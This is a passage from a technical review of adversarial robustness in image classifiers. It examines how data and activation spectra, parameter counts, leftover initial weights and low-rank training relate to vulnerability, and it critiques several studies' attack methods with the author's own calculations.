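Suppose w has length 1 and points along one principal direction. The denominator is then the standard deviation of the images along that direction. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the classification of about 8 percent of the images if the variance is 1, and about 68 percent if it is 0.01 (own calculations). Both classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the second is easier to fool because its margins are typically ten times smaller. In this example, the dataset spectrum changes the classifier's robustness without changing the smoothness of the function.

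Some of these perturbations might change what the image really shows. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore also count only "consistent" attacks, which leave the true class alone. They assume that the true label depends on a second weighted sum, w⋆·x, and require the perturbation to be perpendicular to w⋆. The attacker can then use only w⊥, the part of w that is perpendicular to w⋆, and can move the score by at most ε‖w⊥‖. The probability that a consistent attack exists is

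2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1

If the classifier has learned the true direction exactly, w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists. If the learned direction is 60 degrees off, a consistent attack of length ε reaches as many images as an unrestricted attack of length 0.87ε.

Vilucchio and colleagues use a power-law spectrum, in which the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−β), and keep the total variance fixed. A larger β means a steeper spectrum. The true label depends only on the first direction, and the classifier points 60 degrees away from it. They place the rest of the classifier's weight either on the next ten directions or on the tail. The table applies their formula to 100 directions with an average variance of 1 and a perturbation of length 1 (own calculations).

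| β | Misdirected weights on directions 2–11 | Misdirected weights on directions 12–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 18% |

A steeper spectrum makes the classifier more robust in both cases, mainly because the first direction gains variance, which spreads out the scores and widens the margins. The improvement is smaller when the misdirected weights lie in the tail.

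This assumes that the label follows the direction of largest variance. At fixed total variance, a steeper spectrum gives the first directions more variance and the later ones less. With an unrestricted perturbation of length 0.1 and a classifier that uses a single direction, as before, raising β from 0 to 2 reduces the share of flipped images from 8 to 1 percent if the classifier uses the first direction, but increases it from 8 to 48 percent if it uses the fiftieth (own calculations). In photographs, the first few principal directions mostly describe overall brightness and broad shading, which help little in telling a cat from a dog. A good image classifier may therefore have to use later directions, which a steep spectrum makes more vulnerable to perturbations.

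### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A second theoretical argument for protection concerns smoothness itself. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with few parameters can't fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose the training set has n examples with d pixel values each, scaled so that a typical image has length 1, and the labels contain some noise. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

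L ≳ √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Passing through n points takes about n parameters, but doing so with a constant L takes about nd.

The proof starts with a single fixed function. When the number of dimensions d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs, provided that the data are spread out like a Gaussian cloud or a sphere. Bubeck and Sellke call this condition on the data isoperimetry. The function therefore can't be near 1 on many random images and near −1 on many others. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L².

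The d in this bound comes from assuming that the variance is spread over all directions. If Gaussian data have unequal variances, the same argument gives

L ≳ √(n/(pλ₁))

where λ₁ is the largest variance in any direction and the total variance is 1. With a flat spectrum, λ₁ is 1/d, which gives back the original law. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a bound of this form for a wider family of distributions, including some with heavier tails than a Gaussian, as long as the number of parameters isn't much larger than the number of examples.

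A steep dataset spectrum therefore lowers the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit. For the 100 directions in the table above, the minimum for L = 1 is about 100n with a flat spectrum, 5n with β = 1 and 2n with β = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculations). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reaches a similar limit with a different argument. Without any assumption about how the data are spread out, the guaranteed minimum for L falls to √(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough. These results are all lower bounds, so they allow smoother functions on data with a steep spectrum but don't show that training finds them.

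Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. If the 60,000 digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, more than any robustly trained network had at the time. But this assumes an effective dimension only about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. An effective dimension of 40, which they also cite, would give about 560 million parameters (own calculation), and networks of that size already existed. The prediction is therefore too sensitive to the effective dimension to be a useful test of the law.

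Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a version of the law for classifiers. It replaces the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the scale of the scores, with the average distance to the decision boundary. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each classified at least 99 percent of its training images correctly. They then increased the size of an attack until the label changed, to estimate the distance to the boundary. Wider networks had a larger average distance. This agrees with the law's prediction about p, but the experiments didn't test its predictions about d or the dataset spectrum.

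The function that training finds depends on the model as well as the data, and having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that it is smooth. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proved this by analyzing two simplified kinds of network. The first, a random features model, keeps the random weights in its first layer and trains only the last layer. For a wide class of activation functions, its sensitivity grows with the number of training examples, however many parameters it has. The second approximates a two-layer network by treating it as linear in its weights near their starting values. With a symmetric activation function, its sensitivity is as low as Bubeck and Sellke's law permits.

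The law also applies only if a model fits the noise in its labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier avoids this. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth fit to noisy labels gives a misleading impression of robustness. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits every training label exactly, its squared error under attacks of length ρ is higher on new images than on the training images by at least σ² − L²ρ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. This minimum gap is larger for smoother functions, which have a smaller L.

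### Directions that the training images never use

In the cases discussed so far, a steep spectrum causes harm only when the label depends on a direction of small variance. Melamed and colleagues found another source of harm, which exists even when the label doesn't depend on such directions. They assume that every training image lies in a subspace of pixel space, so the variance in the remaining ℓ directions is exactly zero. MNIST comes close to this, since some corner pixels are black in every image.

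They consider a network with one hidden layer of m units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x)

and train only the weights wᵢ. Each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training images. Such a sum never leaves the subspace, so the part of wᵢ that points out of it keeps its random initial value however long the training lasts. This part has no effect on images in the subspace, because the network multiplies it by zeros. Neither the training loss nor the test accuracy reveals it. But as soon as an attacker adds a perturbation along an off-subspace direction, the network responds through these leftover weights.

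With the usual random initial weights, each entry of wᵢ has variance 1/d, and each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m. At an image that activates k of the m units, the off-subspace gradient is a sum of k random vectors with ℓ entries each, so its squared length is about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues proved that its length is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For images with 784 pixels that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, and with half of the units active, this gives 0.49. If the images instead use about 90 percent of the directions, it gives 0.16 (own calculations).

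A gradient of 0.49 is large for images of this size. If a typical pixel value is around 1, the image has a length of about 28. The scores of the training images closest to the boundary grow only logarithmically with the number of pixels, because training nearly stops once the network classifies them confidently. So as images get larger, a perturbation that cancels such a score becomes very short compared with the image.

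Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes the label. They add up the off-subspace parts of all the weight vectors, with signs that depend on the output weights. The resulting direction is the same for every image in the subspace, apart from its sign, but the required length varies. The proof requires far more unused directions than hidden units (ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d)). With 784 pixels, this condition allows at most three hidden units (own calculation), so the guarantee doesn't cover any network people would use in practice. The bound on the gradient has no such restriction.

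Two simple remedies are to start with smaller weights and to use ℓ2 regularization. If the initial weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so dividing the initial weights by ten also divides this bound by ten. ℓ2 regularization adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size. The training images counteract this shrinkage along directions in the subspace, but not along the unused directions. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights along the unused directions fall to about 2 percent of their initial size after 78,000 steps (own calculation).

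Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal directions. They attacked 200 images separately with perturbations inside the subspace, outside it and without restriction. When they divided the first layer's initial weights by larger factors, the unrestricted attacks and those outside the subspace needed larger perturbations, but attacks inside it needed about the same. The initial weights left over outside the subspace therefore caused much of the network's vulnerability to unrestricted attacks, at least on data that lie exactly in a subspace.

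### Small cues spread over many pixels

Haldar, Xing and Song object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this kind of harm disappears if training runs long enough. As the loss approaches zero, the trained part of the weights keeps growing until the part left over from initialization, which doesn't change, is negligible by comparison. They accept that initial weights can matter because training stops much earlier in practice, but they don't regard them as the main cause.

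Their own explanation requires a small amount of variation outside the subspace. In their model, the images form k clusters, each with a single label, and the content of an image varies in only a few dimensions. Each cluster also has its own small random offset in all pixel directions, with standard deviation τ. All the images in a cluster share this offset and the label, so the offset helps predict the label and the network learns to use it. The offset in any one pixel is tiny, but a weighted sum over g unused directions combines the offsets from all the pixels. An attacker can reverse this cue by changing each pixel slightly.

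Haldar and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence. If the offsets keep a fixed total length as the number of pixels grows, the ℓ2 length of the off-subspace perturbation that fools the network levels off. Its largest change to any pixel shrinks towards zero and is about as large as the offset τ, up to a logarithmic factor. Smaller initial weights and ℓ2 regularization, the remedies for leftover weights, don't remove a cue that the network has learned, and in simulations with such data they improved robustness only slightly. This is the case of a classifier that uses directions of small variance, except that here there are very many of them.

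### Where the weights end up

A single linear example can show both the protection from a high-variance direction and the harm from directions absent from the data. Suppose the images have 784 pixel values, and the classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to the leading direction, which has variance 100. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation of length 1 flips the classification of 8 percent of the images. Suppose the classifier also has random leftover weights in 752 directions in which the images have no component. Their total length is 0.69, the typical value in Melamed and colleagues' network when half of its units are active. The scores on clean images stay the same, but a perturbation of length 1 now flips 52 percent.

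If the spectrum is steeper, with a variance of 400 in the leading direction, the classifier needs a weight of only 0.05 there to produce the same scores. The share of flipped images then falls from 8 to 4 percent without the leftover weights, but only from 52 to 51 percent with them (own calculations). A steeper spectrum therefore makes a classifier much more robust only if the classifier has little weight in the directions of small variance.

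How much a model learns along a direction with small but nonzero variance also depends on how long it trains. When gradient descent with learning rate η fits a linear score by least squares, the error from the initial weights along a direction of variance λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. A direction with a thousandth of the variance therefore takes about a thousand times as long to learn. A steep spectrum leaves many directions almost untrained, even if the data vary at least slightly along all of them.

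A perturbation of length δ can increase the absolute error of a linear prediction by as much as δ‖w‖, where w is the weight vector. Adversarial training therefore penalizes long weight vectors, which makes the model less sensitive to perturbations. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) proves that, for least-squares prediction on Gaussian data with unequal variances, this training ends at the solution of a ridge regression if it converges. Ridge regression with penalty r multiplies the true weight along a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + r). With r = 0.1, a direction of variance 1 keeps 91 percent of its weight and one of variance 0.01 keeps only 9 percent (own calculations). The model therefore relies less on useful information in the small-variance directions, which is one way training for robustness can reduce accuracy.

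The directions the attacker can reach also matter. Vilucchio and colleagues analyse a second model, in which a few hidden variables and some noise generate the image and the attacker can change only the hidden variables. In this model, weights along the unused directions make an attack less likely to succeed, because the noise there spreads out the scores and the attacker can't exploit those weights. An attacker who edits pixels can exploit them, so this protection doesn't extend to the usual kind of adversarial perturbation.

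### Convolutional filters work on patches

Melamed and colleagues prove their theorem for fully connected networks and leave convolutions to future work. Their argument changes considerably for a convolutional layer, where each training step updates a filter by adding a weighted sum of small patches from all positions in all training images. A component of the filter stays unchanged during training only if it is perpendicular to every patch.

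A training set of one 28×28 photograph uses only one of the 784 input directions of a fully connected layer. But a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters receives the photograph's 676 complete patches, which span all nine dimensions of a filter unless the photograph is very unusual. Training can then change the filter's weights in every direction. The relevant spectrum for the convolutional layer is therefore that of the patches, which can be much flatter than that of the dataset.

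The patches can also leave directions unused, and then the singular values of the individual images matter. If every training image has identical rows, each image has rank one, and so does each patch. Away from the image border, the patches span only three of the nine dimensions, so every filter keeps its initial values in the other six directions. A network trained on such vertical stripes could be very sensitive to changes that vary from row to row. Here the steepest possible decay of singular values in single images makes the network more fragile, the reverse of what Ong and colleagues proposed.

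Real photographs vary in all nine directions, but much more in some than in others. If the correlation between two pixels is 0.95 raised to the number of rows plus columns between them, the flattest of the nine principal patterns has about 7,000 times the variance of the roughest (own calculation). If a filter learned at the rates that apply to linear least squares, its response to the roughest pattern would stay close to its initial value for a very long time. Because the layer applies the filter everywhere, an attacker could repeat the rough pattern across the whole image. Whether this changes the label depends on the later layers, and neither Melamed and colleagues nor Haldar and colleagues prove anything about this case.

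The original argument applies more directly to a fully connected final layer, which has separate weights for each position. Haldar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with grey borders added. The borders leave the digits unchanged but widen the gap between the number of pixels and the number of directions the images span. As the borders got wider, smaller ℓ2 perturbations fooled the network, until the effect levelled off. ℓ∞ attacks also became more effective, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

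A possible explanation is that training leaves some weights at their random initial values. A filter produces the same output at a grey border in every training image, so the images provide no information about how a fully connected layer after it should weight changes there. Most of that layer's weights for the border would stay random, and an attacker could exploit them by altering the border. Haldar and colleagues didn't test this by freezing or removing those weights.

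Their experiment with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, is harder to explain this way, because the network averages over all positions before its final layer and so has no separate weights for each position. They trained it to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. By one estimate, the intrinsic dimension of the photographs stayed between 29 and 31, while the number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. The networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as the resolution increased. This fits the dimension-gap theorem, but it also fits the simpler explanation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that gradients grow with the number of pixels, whatever the spectrum of the data. To test which explanation is right, one could keep the resolution fixed and train on images with added variation in the unused directions, independent of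 the labels. If the dataset spectrum is the cause, this should make the network less sensitive along those directions.

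## Does a decaying spectrum inside the network make it smoother and more robust?

The spectrum of a layer's activations can be computed in the same way as the spectrum of the training images, by recording the activations for many images and finding their variances along the principal directions. The most exact known theorem connecting decay with smoothness concerns this activation spectrum, not the singular values of individual images. It shows that if the activations change smoothly with the image, their variances must fall off at a certain minimum rate. Variances that fall off this fast don't guarantee smoothness, however, and forcing a particular decay on networks hasn't consistently made them more robust.

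### Smooth responses need a minimum rate of decay

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, proved the theorem to explain recordings from the brains of mice. Suppose that the variance of many neurons' responses along the n-th principal direction falls as n^(−α). If the images vary in d independent ways, then in the limit of infinitely many neurons the responses can be a differentiable function of the image only if

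α > 1 + 2/d

An explicit example in Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, shows where this formula comes from. The stimulus is a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line, and the neurons come in pairs with the responses

n^(−α/2) · cos nθ and n^(−α/2) · sin nθ

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The variance of each response is proportional to n^(−α). When the line turns slightly, the n-th pair changes at n times its own size, so its squared rate of change is n² · n^(−α). For the whole population, the squared rate is the sum of n^(2−α) over all n, which is finite only if α is greater than 3. That is 1 + 2/d for d = 1.

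In d dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency below k grows as k^d, so the n-th slowest wave has a frequency proportional to n^(1/d). The terms of the sum become n^(2/d−α), and the sum is finite only if α exceeds 1 + 2/d. Giving the largest variances to the slowest waves is the smoothest possible arrangement, so every other code needs a decay at least this fast. Griebel and Li's bound for images uses the same argument. An image with one derivative has singular values that fall at least as fast as n^(−3/2), so their squares fall at least as fast as n^(−3), the same limit as for the angle.

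A real population is finite, so its sum is too. Suppose the code for the angle uses 1,000 frequencies and the vector of responses has length 1. The responses then change at a rate of 259 per radian for α = 1, 25 for α = 2, 2.5 for α = 3 and 1.2 for α = 4. With 2,000 frequencies, the rate for α = 1 nearly doubles to 495, while the rate for α = 4 stays at 1.2 (own calculations). A finite network therefore loses smoothness gradually as α falls, not suddenly at the critical exponent. For stimuli with many dimensions, α has little effect in a finite code of this kind. In 100 dimensions, the 10,000 slowest waves all have a frequency of 1 or √2, so no choice of α can change the typical rate by more than 41 percent (own calculation).

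### The recordings from mice

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice while they saw each of 2,800 ImageNet photographs twice. Neurons respond a little differently each time, so the researchers counted only the variance shared by the two showings. This variance fell roughly as 1/n. Photographs vary in many ways, which makes 2/d small, so 1/n is about the slowest decay that a smooth code allows.

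The 1/n decay in the neurons' responses did not simply come from the power-law spectrum of photographs. It persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, a step that evens out the images' own variances.

Changing the number of dimensions gives a sharper test. The theorem requires an exponent above 1.5 for images that vary in only four ways, and above 3 for a pattern that changes only in its angle. When Stringer and colleagues showed the mice images of reduced dimension, the decay became steeper. Tatsukawa and Teramae report that the measured exponents agree well with 1 + 2/d. The responses therefore decay more steeply when the images differ from one another in fewer ways, but the formula doesn't include the decay of singular values within each image.

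The exponent for photographs is less certain than it first seemed. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that the original method tends to underestimate α, because noise turns the estimated directions away from those in which the signal varies most. They instead made unbiased estimates of the averages of powers of the variances and fitted a spectrum to them. In all seven recordings, two power laws fitted better than one. The first ten variances fall with an exponent of about 0.5 and the rest with about 1.2, whereas the original method gives 1.01. The conclusion is the same in the 2025 journal version.

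The theorem depends only on the tail of the spectrum, and an exponent of 1.2 satisfies it if the photographs vary along more than ten dimensions (own calculation). The mouse's responses may therefore well be smooth, but they no longer appear to be right at the limit. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques using the original method, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law in humans as well.

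### A steep spectrum doesn't make a code smooth

The theorem shows that smoothness implies decay, but the converse is false. A single neuron that is silent for half of the images and fires at full strength for the other half has only one nonzero variance, which is the steepest possible decay, yet its response jumps at the border between the two halves. More generally, shuffling the responses among the images would leave the spectrum unchanged, but similar images would then have unrelated responses. The spectrum doesn't depend on which images are similar, just as the singular values of an image don't depend on the order of its rows.

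Even a smooth code can be easy to disturb. Differentiability guarantees only that the responses change at a finite rate, which can be very large. Multiplying all the responses by 1,000 makes their gradients 1,000 times longer and leaves α unchanged. In the general case, the sum in the derivation is an average over stimuli, so the gradient can be far longer than average at a few images. The theorem also covers only changes that turn one image in the set into another. An attacker can create images outside the set, and a network may respond strongly to those changes through leftover initial weights that don't affect the activation spectrum.

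A code can be accurate without being smooth. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how precisely an ideal observer could read the angle θ from a very large population when both the angle and the neurons are noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for both kinds of noise, the smallest achievable error is 0.01 radians at every exponent up to 3, and it rises to 0.0127 at an exponent of 4 (own calculation from their formula). The error doesn't increase below the critical exponent because the slow waves still carry the information, and a good readout can give little weight to the fast ones. The calculation assumes random noise and the best possible readout, so it doesn't cover attacks. But the later layers of a network could likewise give little weight to an unstable part of an earlier layer's activations, so the spectrum of one layer doesn't determine how stable the final scores are.

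### Exponents in trained networks

Kong and colleagues measured activation spectra in convolutional networks on 2,816 ImageNet photographs and fitted the exponent to components 10 to 999. They compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks had higher exponents across their layers, though still well below 1. All four networks have finite Lipschitz constants, although none could be smooth if the theorem applied to finite networks.

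Adversarial training changed both the spectrum and the robustness, so this comparison can't show that one caused the other. Kong and colleagues compared 40 networks of many designs, 14 of them trained for robustness, and found only a weak correlation of 0.36 between the exponent and accuracy under attack. The exponent therefore accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in accuracy (own calculation). Even this weak correlation depended on the kind of regression they used to choose which layer to measure. Spatial frequency predicted robustness somewhat better. Networks whose units preferred a range of frequencies similar to that of macaque neurons tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.54.

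*Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) compares the layers of a single network, which has eight fully connected layers of 200 ReLU units and classifies MNIST digits. Each layer learns from its own small classifier with fixed random weights, not from an error signal passed back from the end of the network. Jiang and colleagues perturbed the layers with Gaussian noise and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. The decay exponent was below 1 in the first layer and rose with depth, and the deeper layers stayed accurate under stronger perturbations of both kinds.

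As the Gaussian noise grew, accuracy fell almost linearly with the exponent in the first three layers. When the exponent was above about 1, it stayed nearly constant even under strong noise. The pattern was less regular under FGSM, and a weak attack could raise or lower the exponent depending on the attack's strength.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Noise flattens the spectrum by adding variance in every direction, and it also causes mistakes, so accuracy and the exponent would fall together even if neither affected the other. The comparison between layers has a different problem. Jiang and colleagues perturbed each layer's input using the same values of ε, from 0.1 to 4. If the deeper layers receive larger activations, the same ε disturbs them less. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the exponent to only the first ten components, which hold more than 95 percent of the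 variance, but the theorem concerns the tail of the spectrum.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) also trained a network one layer at a time, adding a loss term that keeps the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value slightly above one. Their network has three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28×28 grey pixels, it was about as accurate as a network with ordinary training, and it lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise. The spectra of both networks followed a broken power law, as in the mouse, but the tail was steeper in the layerwise network. Ren and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's weakness to its slower decay.

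The robustness could also come from wider margins between classes, with the steep tail as a by-product. The averages of ten classes span at most nine directions, so from about the tenth component onward the spectrum mostly reflects differences between images of the same class. This may also be why Jiang and colleagues saw the variances drop suddenly near the tenth component. Training that pulls the images of a class together shrinks the tail and can also move images away from the class boundary. In any case, a one-step attack such as FGSM is too weak to establish how robust the network is.

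### Imposing a spectrum during training

Forcing a network to have a chosen spectrum is a more direct test of cause and effect. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) did this with networks for MNIST in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. They added a loss term that compares each variance from the tenth onward with a 1/n curve and penalizes variances above the curve more heavily than those below it. They chose an exponent of 1 because they assumed that the digits vary in so many ways that 2/d is negligible. For any finite d, though, an exponent of exactly 1 is slightly too small to satisfy the theorem.

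The first network has one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalization. The penalty clearly improved its accuracy under FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack, without any training on attacked images. It also spread the variance over many more directions than in the ordinary network. The network therefore became more robust while its spectrum became flatter overall, the opposite of what we would expect if a steep decay were protective.

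In deeper networks, the effect depended on the architecture. With three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, imposing the 1/n curve on only the last layer produced the intended spectrum but did not improve robustness, while imposing it on all three did. In a convolutional network with layers of 16 and 32 channels followed by 1,000 fully connected units, imposing the curve on the last hidden layer was enough to improve robustness, and including the earlier layers added little.

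Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer of the fully connected network, giving all its directions the same variance. This made the network easier to fool, and a 1/n spectrum in the next layer didn't restore its robustness. Like batch normalization, whitening amplifies components that vary little, so later layers receive activations that are already unstable, even if those layers have a 1/n spectrum.

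In *Different spectral representations in optimized artificial neural networks and brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) tried a range of exponents instead of assuming that 1 is best. They penalized the difference between the measured slope and a target slope. They used tanh units in architectures similar to those of Nassar and colleagues, and the same two attacks. For each network, they chose an attack strength ε that roughly halved its accuracy.

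| Network | Images | ε | Exponent with the best clean accuracy | Exponent with the best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 2,000 units | MNIST | 0.05 | about 3 | robustness rises with the exponent |
| Three hidden layers of 1,000 units | MNIST | 0.05 | 2.4 | about 2 |
| Two convolutional layers | MNIST | 0.1 | lower values | no clear peak |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | below 1 | about 3 |

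The convolutional network for CIFAR-10 fits the idea of protective decay best, but it became more robust at the expense of some clean accuracy. The attack was also mild, with an ε of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit of 8/255. On the digits, a stronger penalty helped the convolutional network only against PGD, and the exponent made little difference. The shallow network became more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, which stayed between 93 and 95 percent whatever the exponent.

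For networks with one hidden layer, the two studies seem to contradict each other, since flattening the spectrum helped in one and steepening it helped in the other. The networks differ in their activation functions and batch normalization. The penalties also differ, as Nassar and colleagues fix the individual variances in the tail, while Gerum and colleagues fix only a fitted slope. If robustness depended mainly on the exponent, these details shouldn't reverse the result. Gerum and colleagues suggest that using few directions may help a network whose task has only ten classes, whereas a brain has to perform many tasks.

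Both studies also use a weak form of PGD, at least as they write it. Each step moves a pixel by 0.01 times its gradient, rather than by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. A pixel moves by 0.05 in 40 steps only if its gradient averages at least 0.125 (own calculation). When a network is very confident about an image, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and the attack barely changes the image. A penalty that makes a network more confident, or pushes its tanh units into the flat ends of their range, could therefore make this attack fail without making the network more robust. FGSM doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, but it takes only one step. Neither study uses AutoAttack or anything comparable, so weak attacks may explain part of the improvements.

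Nassar and colleagues compared their spectral penalty with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. Networks trained with the gradient penalty withstood both FGSM and PGD better, although their activations didn't follow a 1/n curve. The weak form of PGD favours these networks because its steps shrink with the gradient, but FGSM has no such bias. Under random noise, the two methods differed less, and the spectral penalty did better in the convolutional network. The spectral penalty may therefore help against noise, but reducing the gradient directly was more effective against attacks.

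## What changes when networks are trained on images with altered spectra?

Other researchers have changed the training images, rather than penalizing a network's activations, and then attacked the resulting networks. Training on low-rank images made ImageNet networks somewhat harder to fool but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks fell considerably even though the singular values of every image and the dataset spectrum stayed the same.

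### Training on low-rank images

Jere and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on rank-k approximations of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training images and measured their accuracy on unaltered test images. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of targeted PGD, which alters an image to make the network choose a particular wrong class, using an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The recovery rate in the table is apparently the share of attacked images that the network still labelled correctly.

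| Dataset | Rank of training images | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | full (32) | 95.21% | 99.93% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 95.41% | 99.70% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.90% | 99.43% | 0.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet | full (224) | 78.35% | 95.87% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 73.99% | 81.81% | 7.07% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 70.16% | 73.99% | 8.57% |
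| ImageNet | 30 | 69.07% | 73.19% | 5.15% |

On ImageNet, reducing the images from full rank to rank 30 lowered the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points and clean accuracy by 9. Rank 50 was enough for nearly all of the improvement in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at every rank, although rank 5 keeps about the same fraction of a small image's patterns as rank 30 does of a 224-pixel one. The attack's limit of 4/255 may have been too high for CIFAR-10, because a moderate gain in robustness doesn't show when nearly every attack succeeds. A weaker attack might have revealed one.

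The ImageNet result also overstates the networks' robustness because the attack was targeted. At rank 30, about 27 percent of the attacks failed to produce the chosen class, but the network recovered the correct label for only 5 percent of the images. The other 22 percent received some third label, which would count as a success for an attacker who only wants a mistake. If the recovery rate measures correct labels, the most robust of these networks kept less than 9 percent accuracy under attack, and the rank-30 network was less robust than the rank-50 one.

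The results don't fit an explanation based on the slope of the singular values either. Ong and colleagues measure the slope over the 5th to 25th singular values of each colour channel. A rank-30 approximation leaves these values unchanged, yet the ImageNet networks became harder to fool. A rank-5 approximation keeps the 5th and sets the 6th to 25th to zero, the steepest possible drop, yet the CIFAR-10 networks remained about as easy to fool.

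Jere and colleagues used only this one attack, and a stronger one might have removed much of the gain. They also give no certified bound, which would be a proof that no perturbation within some limit can change the label. They say adversarial training works better. They didn't measure gradients or margins, so the gain, if real, could come from a smoother function, wider margins or both.

### The ranks that ordinary and robust networks use

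To find out how much networks rely on small singular values, Jere and colleagues rebuilt 1,000 ImageNet validation images at every possible rank and classified the results with networks trained on unaltered images. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose sharply between rank 50 and rank 100 and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at about rank 15. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on full-rank images but more accurate at low ranks, by over 20 percentage points at some ranks on both datasets. The pattern was similar for networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

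Jere and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks depend on patterns with small singular values, which people can hardly see, and that adversarially trained networks depend on those with large ones. The first conclusion needs qualification. A network trained on rank-50 images reached 70 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the 50 patterns with the largest singular values contain most of the information needed. An ordinary network may do badly on rank-50 images partly because it has never seen images like them. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) similarly reports that a short period of further training on blurred images recovers much of the accuracy lost to blur.

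Jere and colleagues also did the reverse, deleting the largest singular values from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting images are very hard for a person to interpret. Networks trained without the two, three and ten largest singular values classified 31.71, 28.02 and 11.19 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The small singular values therefore contain some information about the class. These accuracies probably understate how much, because the test images included the patterns with the largest singular values, which the networks had never seen in training. Jere and colleagues didn't attack these networks, so the experiment doesn't show that the features they learned are fragile.

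### Reversing the frequencies leaves both spectra unchanged

Removing small singular values from photographs usually removes high frequencies too. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) changed the frequencies directly. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of fixed cosine waves, and estimated how far an image is from the decision boundary in each frequency band. This distance is the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that uses only waves from that band and changes the network's label. They searched for this perturbation with a version of DeepFool, which may not find the shortest one.

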